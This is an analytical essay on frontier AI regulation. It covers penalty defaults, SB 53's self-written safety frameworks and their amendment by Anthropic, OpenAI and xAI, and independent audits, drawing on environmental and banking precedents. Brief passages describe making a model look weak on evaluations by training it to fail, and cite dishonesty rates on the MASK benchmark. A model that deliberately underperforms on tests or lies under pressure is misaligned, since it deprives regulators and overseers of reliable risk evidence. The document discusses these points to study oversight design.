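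The Cato Institute's *Too Much Questionable Information* argues that Proposition 65 imposes significant costs on many businesses through legal fees and settlements. Cranor counts the burden of proof and the meaningful sanctions among the reasons the law has been reasonably effective at reducing exposure. These claims can both be true, since the threat of a lawsuit deters polluters only if lawsuits are expensive. Attempts to pass similar laws failed in Ohio, New York, Massachusetts, Illinois and Texas.

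The lesson about easy exits applies fairly directly to AI. If developers could leave a burdensome regime by stating that a model "may pose catastrophic risks", every developer would make that statement, including those with harmless models.

### The builders and the songbird

The Endangered Species Act began with an ordinary prohibition. Section 9 forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal, and the regulations extend the ban to altering its habitat in a way that kills or injures it. The ban can stop logging or building altogether on private land where a listed animal lives.

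In 1982, Congress amended the Endangered Species Act to allow exceptions to its ban on harming protected animals. Developers on San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, had wanted to build houses where protected butterflies lived. They had offered to build on less of the land, replant native species on the rest and pay for its upkeep, which might have left the butterflies better off than the ban would. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service liked the offer but had no power to accept it. The amendment lets the service permit some incidental harm to a species if the landowner submits a satisfactory habitat conservation plan.

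For years, few landowners applied. A plan was expensive, the service had wide discretion to refuse it, and enforcement was so patchy that a landowner who cleared his land without one would probably get away with it. If a ban would cost a landowner 100 but the authorities enforce it one time in a hundred, the default costs him 1 on average. As in the model, he stays with the default and reveals nothing.

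Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt made the threat believable in the 1990s. Suburbs were rapidly replacing the coastal scrub where the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, lives. Listing the bird under the act put development at risk across much of San Diego, Orange and Riverside counties. Landowners and local officials joined conservationists and federal agents to draw up regional plans that set aside thousands of acres as reserves. By September 2001, landowners across the country had negotiated more than 360 plans covering 30 million acres.

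To get a plan approved, landowners had to disclose species counts, vegetation types, habitat needs and the pressures on the land. Karkkainen doubts that a central agency could have written conservation measures in such local detail. However, he counts only plans and acres, which don't show how the animals fared. Some landowners in southern California complained that the process looked like extortion, and he concedes that there is a fine line between a principled penalty default and extortion.

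At first, the service's discretion discouraged landowners from applying, because they might pay for a plan and still be refused. Later, it gave officials a great deal of leverage over people who had no other way to build. The model avoids both problems by assuming that the law states the test in advance. That would be hard to do for AI, because researchers still disagree about what a good test is.

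Leaving a default can also deprive the public of information. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a long impact statement before doing anything that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies often add measures that bring the expected harm below "significant" and then write a much shorter assessment. Karkkainen sees this as a simple way to get agencies to do less damage. Critics reply that an agency chooses those measures without the full study that might have shown better ones. Similarly, if a frontier AI law made a detailed public risk report the default, a developer that avoided the report by making its models safer would reduce the risk to the public but also tell the public less about it.

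### What it should take to leave

Each of these laws needed an altering rule, which sets out how a party can leave the default. In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) argues that lawmakers should consider the burden of leaving, the consequences of various kinds of error, and the harm that leaving may do to other people, so they should not always make leaving as easy as possible. A letter to the state seems enough for a developer that wants to change the schedule of its SB 53 risk summaries, because the state still receives them. Leaving an inspection regime exposes other people to more danger, so a developer should have to prove more before it can do so.

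The harder problem is that every test of a model makes some errors. Suppose that evidence costs 2 to prepare and that a developer saves 8 if its model passes. The developer of a high-risk model gains from trying only if the chance of passing by luck is better than one in four. A safe developer makes the same calculation, and will not file if the test is so erratic that it expects to fail more than three times in four.

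Allowing retries changes the result. Suppose an automated test costs 0.5 to run and a high-risk model passes it one time in ten. A developer that can run the test repeatedly and file only the best result needs ten runs on average to get a pass. Those runs cost 5, which is still less than 8, and the regulator receives a genuine pass from a high-risk model. Requiring developers to file every run would prevent this if the regulator could detect omitted runs. Having someone else run the test would prevent it more reliably.

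### How banks emptied a default

In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis (2013) studied a default whose opponents controlled how people opted out of it. When a customer spends more than is in her account, the bank may cover the difference and charge a fee. Among banks studied in 2006, the median overdraft on a debit card purchase was about $20 and the median fee was $27. If the customer repaid the $20 within a week, that fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of over 7,000%. The 14% of customers who overdrew five or more times a year paid more than 90% of the fees.

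Since 2010, American banks have had to get a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments. Without consent, the bank declines the transaction. Willis calls this a policy default, which regulators hope people will keep, whereas a penalty default is meant to make people opt out. The overdraft rule is therefore a test of altering rules, which govern how people opt out of a default, rather than of whether a default can force people to reveal information.

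The regulators had written the altering rule with some care. To leave the default, a customer had to take an active step after receiving a notice limited to specified information about overdrafts. The bank had to give her the same account terms whether or not she left the default, and send her a confirmation if she did.

Banks mostly kept to the letter of these rules. They sent customers stamped cards with a box to tick and put a consent button on cash machines. Some stationed staff beside the machines, and some telephoned customers who often overdrew. New customers had to tick one box or another to open an account, so keeping the default took as much effort as leaving it. Some existing customers had to click a button to accept or reject the default before they could reach their online accounts.

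| Accounts | Share that left the default |
|---|---|
| All accounts at a group of large banks, end of 2010 | 15% |
| Moderate overdraft users at those banks (4 to 10 in the first half of 2010) | 35% |
| Heavy overdraft users at those banks (more than 10) | 45% |
| Heavy users at the banks with the highest rates | 66% |
| New accounts at some large banks, 2012 | Over 50% |
| All accounts at community banks that offered overdrafts | 60% |

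The customers who paid the most fees were the most likely to leave the default, although the regulators had particularly wanted to protect them. Their choices probably did not all reflect a settled preference. In a 2012 survey of people who had overdrawn in the past year, over 75% said they would rather have a debit card payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

For comparison, when one group of employers enrolled new staff in a pension plan unless the staff objected, over 85% took part, nearly double the earlier rate. Employers generally wanted their staff in the plan. Willis concludes that a default meant to protect people is unlikely to last if a motivated firm opposes it, the firm can reach the people concerned, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. She thinks lawmakers also need substantive regulation in such cases.

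Still, the overdraft default seems to have been better than none, even if it did not protect many of the people who needed it most. More than half of the heavy users at the large banks kept it. Willis cites an estimate that banks' overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, but that figure includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the rule did not cover, so the fees it did cover probably fell by a larger share. In *Making Consumer Finance Work*, Sarin (2019) used a decade of data from every bank and zip code in the United States and found that the change in the overdraft market had made consumers better off.

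Developers could probably get around a similar default for AI in the same way. Suppose a law entitled every business customer to a model's full safety test results unless the customer declined them. A developer that disliked the law would add a "decline and continue" button to its sign-up page. A small firm in a hurry would press it, though a bank with its own lawyers might not. Third parties whom the results might have protected would have no say in the choice.

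A penalty default is less exposed to this problem, because a developer needs a regulator's approval to opt out and cannot rush the regulator into clicking a button. But the developer would regain control over opting out if it could choose its own test. SB 53 leaves large developers to write and amend their own frameworks, so compliance with a framework would be a poor test for exempting a developer from any duty.

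### The nearest equivalent in AI law

The American state laws include no such waiver. A developer above the thresholds for computing power and revenue has the same duties even if it can show that its models are safe.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a default that makes developers reveal what they know. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its provider must meet the act's duties for such models. When the provider notifies the European Commission of the model, it may argue that the model is an exception and poses no such risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficiently substantiated, the duties remain.

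The default is probably not burdensome enough to make the leading developers reveal what they know. They already publish safety frameworks in California, and several have signed the EU's Code of Practice, so complying in Europe may add less work than arguing with the Commission would. The exit is more useful to a company that has used a lot of computing power to train a model with no dangerous abilities. Such a company can also prove its case fairly easily, because its model will do badly on tests of dangerous abilities without the company doing anything to lower its scores.

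A bad result is also easy to fake. A developer can make a capable model look weak by giving it few attempts or poor tools, or by training it to fail certain questions. Evidence of weakness that comes only from the developer is therefore close to the case where faking costs 3. The Commission's power to reject an argument makes this exit much better than a Proposition 65 label, but only if its staff can test the model well enough to notice the faking. The act also doesn't define "sufficiently substantiated", so a provider faces some of the uncertainty that once kept landowners from filing habitat plans.

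Proposals for safety cases go further, because the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. If a law banned release until the reviewer was persuaded, the ban would cost a leading developer far more than 15. Every developer would file a safety case, as under the default that costs 20, so the regulator would learn nothing from the decision to file. It would have to learn from the contents of each case, which requires the expertise that a penalty default is supposed to make less necessary.

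A waiting period before release would be a milder default, but its cost would differ between developers. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a cautious company with loyal customers only 1, but would cost a reckless company in a close race 20. The cautious company waits rather than spend 2 on evidence, while the reckless one spends 15 to avoid the wait. The public loses nothing if that spending makes the reckless company's models safe, but if it only gets the same models through the test, the regulator will have exempted the more dangerous developer.

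## What happens when developers write their own duties and may change them?

SB 53 makes a large frontier developer's safety framework legally binding but leaves most of its contents to the developer. A company that skips testing a model for its ability to help make biological weapons breaks the law only if it promised to run that test and had not withdrawn the promise. Developers can therefore drop many of their duties by revising their frameworks, without asking anyone for a waiver.

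### What the act fixes

Section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. The table covers the five that matter most for amendments and releases.

| Subject | What the developer must describe | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | How it sets and assesses thresholds | Which capabilities count, and at what level |
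| Mitigations | How it applies them in light of the assessments | Which ones, and how strong |
| Release and heavy internal use | How it reviews risks and mitigations before deciding | Whether a bad result stops the release |
| Outside testers | How it uses them | Which ones, how often, and with how much access |
| Updates | What triggers them | When to change the framework, and why |

The other five are the use of recognised standards, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of the developer's own use of its models.

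Because the wording is "describes how", a framework can cover the subject by accurately describing feeble mitigations. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. That is a fair description of SB 53, but less so of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mitigate systemic risks as well as describe them.

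Europe's Code of Practice also limits how companies set their thresholds. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. California has no such rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes the European measure.

Verb choice also affects how much a framework binds the developer that wrote it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, states that OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts. OpenAI cannot violate this provision by failing to seek input, but it could if the provision used "will" instead.

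A framework that requires little of the developer also makes its other disclosures less informative. If the framework calls for few risk assessments, there may be little to summarise in the report on each new model.

Frameworks varied widely just before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them and compared the median developer with the best score any developer achieved on each criterion. On risk governance, the median was 20% and the best scores came to 75%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the figures were 17% and 39%. The median developer could have strengthened its framework considerably by copying promises its competitors had already made, but the law does not require this.

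### Thirty days to explain

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The act does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. A company that stopped running an expensive test could probably satisfy the requirement by truthfully explaining that it stopped because its competitors had.

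Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release. On 1 March it drops the promise. On 10 March it releases a model that no outsider has tested. It publishes the new framework, with its reasons, on 30 March, so the public learns about the change 20 days after the release.

It isn't certain that a company may lawfully follow a changed framework before publishing it. The company would argue that the 30 days allowed for publishing a change make sense only if the change can take effect before publication. The Attorney General could reply that the act requires compliance with a published framework, so an unpublished version cannot replace the one on the website. The California Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which helps the Attorney General. But the company's reading seems more natural, since the legislature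 could easily have required publication first.

Even with the delay, the transparency report due by 10 March must summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, so an attentive reader would notice that there were none. But that reader couldn't tell whether the company had changed its framework or broken it. If the company meanwhile claimed to be following the version on its website, it might also violate the ban on materially misleading statements about compliance.

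A developer may set itself a stricter procedure for changing its framework than the statute requires. Because the framework must explain how the company updates it, a promise to publish every change a month in advance would be binding, at least until the company amended that promise. OpenAI's framework instead repeats the statutory requirement to publish within 30 days of a material update. OpenAI's legal team oversees changes, and two boards or board committees review the material ones.

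The altering rule, which sets out how developers can change their duties, demands something much closer to posting a letter than to persuading a regulator. Developers must follow the process, but they can choose most of what the duties require.

### The price of an extra promise

Imagine a developer that is deciding whether to add ten commitments to its framework. It thinks that each has a 5% chance of being breached in a given year, perhaps because a test runs late or a team misreads an instruction. If the state caught every breach and imposed the maximum penalty of $1 million each time, the expected cost would be

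10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $0.5 million a year.

A developer would face no penalty for leaving the commitments out. Half a million dollars will not decide much by itself for a large frontier developer, but the incentive is still odd, because a company that promises more exposes itself to more penalties, even if it is the safer company.

A developer that can amend its own framework risks less when it makes a commitment. If it can foresee four out of five breaches and change the framework before they happen, the expected penalty falls to $0.1 million. This makes companies more willing to write ambitious commitments, but those commitments are worth less because companies are most likely to remove the ones that have become hard to keep.

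| Choice | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|
| Leave the ten commitments out | $0 |
| Include them and amend before four breaches in five | $0.1 million |
| Include them and never amend | $0.5 million |
| Include them, never amend, and lose $20 million of business with each breach | $10.5 million |

The last row concerns reputation, which people often cite as the reason companies will write good frameworks anyway. Customers and journalists may punish a company for promising too little, but they may punish it more for breaking a promise. With a reputational loss of $20 million at stake, each commitment has to bring in more than $1.05 million a year for the developer to gain by making it, compared with $50,000 without that loss.

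Whether commitments bring in that much depends on who reads them. A bank might refuse to buy a model whose developer promises no security testing. It is less likely to pay for a promise that mainly protects strangers, for the same reason that customers in the earlier examples paid for only part of a model's safety. A bank that cares about a promise can also ask for it in its contract, where the developer has more freedom to cap its liability.

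Staff may be a better check. Some of them joined because of the company's commitments, and they will notice when the company drops one. SB 53 also requires a large developer to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations, including breaches of the framework. But what an employee can report depends on the framework's text here too. She can report that the company skipped a test the framework requires. If the framework doesn't require the test, she has to believe that omitting it creates a specific and substantial danger to the public, which is much harder to be sure of.

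Courts may also use developers' safety frameworks as evidence in negligence cases. Someone injured by a model could cite a promise that the developer abandoned, or a rival's framework to show that a precaution was feasible. Leaving out a commitment therefore carries some legal risk. But a company's lawyers may still advise leaving it out, because a promise that the company made and then dropped would look worse to a jury than a precaution it had never mentioned.

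A higher penalty would not fix this. If California raised the maximum to $100 million, the ten commitments would cost up to $50 million a year, and developers would have a much stronger reason to leave them out. Large penalties for breaking self-written rules work best when the law also sets minimum requirements for those rules.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2024 version kept that commitment.

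Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's commitment to pause scaling or delay new models. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider it would no longer abide by that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

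Anthropic still commits to delay, but in narrower circumstances that depend on its competitors. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to keep up but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic itself judges which of these situations it is in.

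Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It said its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models appear before they finish. Government action had been slow. Some safeguards required at higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. The policy adds that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* notes that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down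 alone without regulators' involvement.

Anthropic considered keeping the old wording and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new version as more or less giving up on hard commitments. He still gives the company some credit, because he thinks breaking commitments openly is more honest than breaking them quietly just before a release.

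The old promise may also have distorted the evidence. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which tracks such policies, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but a company that has to stop work when its own test gives an unwelcome result has a strong motive to doubt the test. Version 3.0 replaces the pause with reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, and requires outside review if a highly capable model's report has significant redactions. This may yield franker assessments, because admitting to a danger no longer automatically stops the work, but it also means the company can admit to a danger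 without changing what it does.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company had always kept the right to revise its policy, including key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought otherwise, but critics should not have been wholly surprised by a revision.

Some of the policy's smaller amendments have loosened it and others have tightened it, according to the version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated a stricter set of safeguards, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats its security had to withstand, and called this a minor revision.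 In April 2026, it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By the end of May 2026, the policy was on version 3.3, its fourth version in just over three months.

SB 53 appears to have constrained little of this, because Anthropic does not use the Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with it. Shortly before the act took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes that framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. The promise to pause was therefore always voluntary, and withdrawing it did not trigger the 30-day rule. Anthropic's own procedure is stricter on timing than the statute, since the company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

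The Attorney General might argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, which the act defines as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy fits that definition quite closely. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this argument, because it states in a footnote that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning rather than any statutory one, and that separate documents deal with SB 53. A court would probably accept this division, because the act requires only "a" framework and does not forbid other safety policies.

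### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI also keeps its legal framework apart from its voluntary one. Its Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and the second version, from April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Fortune (2025) reported that the same version drew criticism for an escape clause, under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

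On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its safety framework under the European Code of Practice. OpenAI said it did so to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements. It still uses its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The binding document borrows some thresholds from the older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. Its second and third tiers for biological weapons repeat that framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, but the binding document doesn't attach a particular safeguard to each tier. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and assesses the remaining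 risk by the scale and probability of harm given the safeguards in place. Only the Preparedness Framework explicitly requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

The binding document is firmer in one respect, because it has no clause about rivals. It also commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail. These are real duties, since an investigator could establish that OpenAI had written no justification, but it would be much harder to show that an existing one had reached the wrong conclusion.

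SB 53 also covers what OpenAI says about its voluntary Preparedness Framework, because the act bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI departed from the framework, that would not itself violate the act, but telling the public that it was still following the framework could. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and unclear wording in a framework makes this exemption easier to use. OpenAI has already defended one disputed release by calling a passage of the Preparedness Framework ambiguous.

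A company may have a legitimate reason to keep two documents: it may want to experiment with new safety practices without making each experiment a legal duty. Without a separate document, it might not write the ambitious version at all. However, the public may read that version and assume that the state can enforce it.

### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's thresholds are the easiest to follow, because they were numbers. xAI (2025) published a draft in February 2025 that left them blank. Beside a test of practical virology, on which experts averaged 22.1%, it wrote "X%" and gave 15% as an example.

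By August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had filled in two figures, neither for the virology test. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and had a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time could pass, and Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored almost exactly that. She also reports that within a week of adopting the threshold, xAI released a coding model that exceeded it.

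xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote for SB 53 at the end of December, kept both numbers and repeated a plan to add more. It also shows the statute changing a company's text. In August, xAI had focused on misuse that might cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the act's definition, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

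The version of xAI's framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 contains neither number. Under it, the company proceeds with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The document gives no reason for removing the thresholds and has no changelog. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes, but not necessarily in the framework itself, so the missing explanation doesn't by itself prove a violation.

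Some of the new wording in xAI's document matches OpenAI's framework from a month earlier, including a sentence about reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's framework lists those tiers, but xAI's document does not define any.

The public may have lost little from the change, because the honesty threshold was a poor measure of catastrophic risk. A critic argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model turning against its developers. The revised framework adds harmful manipulation to the main risks that xAI assesses and makes acceptable risk a condition of continuing development. METR had found no condition for halting development in the August version. A law that held xAI to its first attempt would have preserved a bad test and discouraged the company from adding better ones.

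The new duty is broader than the old one but much harder to break. Anyone could have compared a published MASK score with 50%, but outsiders can't check a model against a standard of acceptability that xAI applies itself. To prove a breach, the state would probably have to show that xAI never made the determination, or made it in bad faith.

Not every revision weakens a framework. In April 2026, for example, Google DeepMind added a set of capability levels to its framework to spot less extreme risks sooner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened over time, but its criticism is as much about the lack of clear justification as about the changes themselves.

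### What companies write when they must explain

Corporate governance has a longer record of rules that companies may depart from if they explain why. British listed companies have worked under this approach, known as "comply or explain", since the 1990s. Their code sets out good practice, such as having different people as chair and chief executive.

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance with the UK governance code increased over the period, even though companies were free to depart from it. But companies that did depart often explained their decision in standard wording, which tells shareholders little about why the departure suits that company.

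The rise in compliance probably doesn't carry over to SB 53. In Britain, somebody other than the company writes the code. A company whose chair is also its chief executive must explain why, even if it has always had that arrangement, and shareholders can compare it with companies that follow the provision. Under SB 53, a developer explains only changes to its own earlier text. One that promised outside testing and then stopped must publish a justification, but one that never promised it has nothing to explain. The rule is therefore most demanding for companies that began with the most ambitious frameworks.

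The weak explanations are more likely to carry over to frontier AI. British shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares when an explanation is poor, yet many companies still wrote boilerplate. The strangers whom a frontier model might harm can do neither. Anthropic gave a long and specific account of why it dropped the pause, so detailed explanations are possible, but no statute required it. xAI's June framework shows how little a company may choose to put in the document itself.

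A common code for AI would bring the rule closer to the British one. Gallagher suggests following American accounting, where an expert body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. She also reports Dean Ball's reply that SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Anthropic's trouble with its biology thresholds partly supports him. But Ball objects mainly to legislators writing technical standards, and a body of specialists could revise a threshold without leaving each developer free to revise its own.

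Developers now ask for common rules. Anthropic says in its policy that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate. OpenAI has called for mandatory national requirements, arguing that AI that speeds up its own development requires more than voluntary commitments. Both companies may hope to shape the rules, but the economic reasoning for common rules is sound. A developer that alone spends two months on a safeguard before release can lose customers to its rivals, whereas if all developers must spend the two months, each roughly keeps its place in the market.

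Until such a standard exists, anyone checking a developer's compliance has to use the developer's own text. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because she thinks the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

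## Should independent audits be required or rewarded?

An independent auditor can check whether a developer did what its safety framework promised (a compliance audit) and can also judge whether those promises are good enough (usually called an adequacy assessment). A developer with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance audit every year and still have unsafe models.

Lawmakers have tried both requiring audits and giving some protection from lawsuits to developers that volunteer to be audited. The European Union sets the safety duty and lets each company choose how to show that it has complied.

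### Audits that a developer cannot refuse

The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit from January 2026. Illinois became the first state to enact such a requirement, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois requirement applies from January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that New York already required a single audit when a developer became large enough to be covered, but this does not match the duties in New York's amended act.

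The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require both kinds of check. Representative Lori Trahan published its text in July 2026, and the text lists Representative Jay Obernolte as the introducer.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of covered models | Large frontier developers | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
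| Auditor | Third party | Competent third party with no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse | As in Illinois | Organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Scope | The bill's safety duties | The act's duties on frameworks, model reports and honest statements | The developer's own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate |
| Access | Unredacted materials | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The same, plus staff and systems | Unredacted materials, staff and systems |
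| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Publication | Redacted report; full report to the Attorney General on request | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | As in Illinois | As in Illinois; full report to the government at once |

A compliance audit is only as demanding as the duties it covers. Because SB 1047 would have banned the release of unreasonably risky models, an auditor would have had to judge whether the model was safe. The bill also would have required each developer's safety protocol to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

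Illinois has no such requirement, so its auditors will struggle to test promises as vague as OpenAI's "holistic judgment". The audit report's section on internal controls may be more informative. The auditor must assess these controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. An auditor who interviewed enough people would probably notice if a company had an impeccable framework but nobody consulted its safety chief.

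The Illinois audit also leaves out the duty to report critical safety incidents, because it covers only the act's section on frameworks and published reports. An auditor would therefore examine incident reporting only as far as the framework describes it. Oddly, the Illinois General Assembly is stricter about federal substitutes, whose audits must cover both incident reporting and risk assessments.

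Redactions are another weakness. Illinois officials can ask to see the audit report, but the developer may give them a redacted copy. If the auditor finds a problem in a system that the developer considers a trade secret, the developer may black out the finding for the state as well as the public. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General the full report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would get the full adequacy assessment at the same time as the developer, and officials could challenge redactions in the public version.

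Whether a developer would rather skip an audit depends partly on the penalty. The maximum in Illinois is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. If an audit costs $4 million, as in the earlier example, and skipping it counts as one violation, breaking the law is cheaper than obeying it, not counting damage to the company's reputation. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $1 million, but each further day of a violation counts separately, so maximum fines for a skipped audit would pass $4 million within a week.

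### Judging whether a framework is good enough

TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that the Illinois bill would make private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications to guide them, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The objection seems weak when an audit only checks whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it is much stronger when the audit has to assess adequacy.

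Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic. People who test AI models have no special authority on that question, and two honest assessors could easily disagree. The bill partly deals with this by requiring each assessor to submit its benchmarks and methods before it gets a licence. That makes its assessments more consistent but doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept.

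An assessor could recommend changes but could not impose them. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do in response. The assessor would then have seven days to give its opinion of that plan, and the government would receive the opinion within 30 days of the original report. The bill would fine developers that skip these steps, but the section on assessments sets no fine for rejecting the advice and leaves regulators to decide when corrective action becomes mandatory. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the model.

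All of this depends on finding assessors. The duty would begin a year after the government first licensed an organisation with the capacity to do the work, so it would never begin if no suitable organisation applied. Illinois set a fixed date instead. Representative Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, told colleagues that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the audits. He may be right about compliance audits, which resemble work that accountants already do, but the accounting firms have less experience judging whether a model could deceive its developer.

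### Who chooses the auditor

Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose and pay its auditor, although the Act's adequacy assessors need a licence. Both forbid the developer to make the fee depend on the result, but the auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because it wants to be hired again. If an auditor makes $1 million a year in profit from a client it expects to keep for five years, it loses $5 million if a critical report drives that client away. Very few large frontier developers exist, so a specialist firm might struggle to replace even one of them.

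The best evidence on this problem comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly audits from outside firms that they chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment they ran there with 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, auditors were randomly assigned and received a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team went back to some plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

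Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat visits. But it does show that requiring an audit may achieve very little if the audited company controls the auditor's income. Gujarat's factories had been obeying the audit requirement, but most of what they submitted about the worst polluters was untrue.

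A frontier AI law could copy much of this design. The state could collect a fee from every large developer, assign the auditors itself and send a second team to repeat part of the work. Random assignment would be less useful with only a few qualified auditors, and a developer might reasonably object to showing its most sensitive systems to a new firm every year. Repeat checks seem more practical. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an earlier one, which is close to what the second team did in Gujarat.

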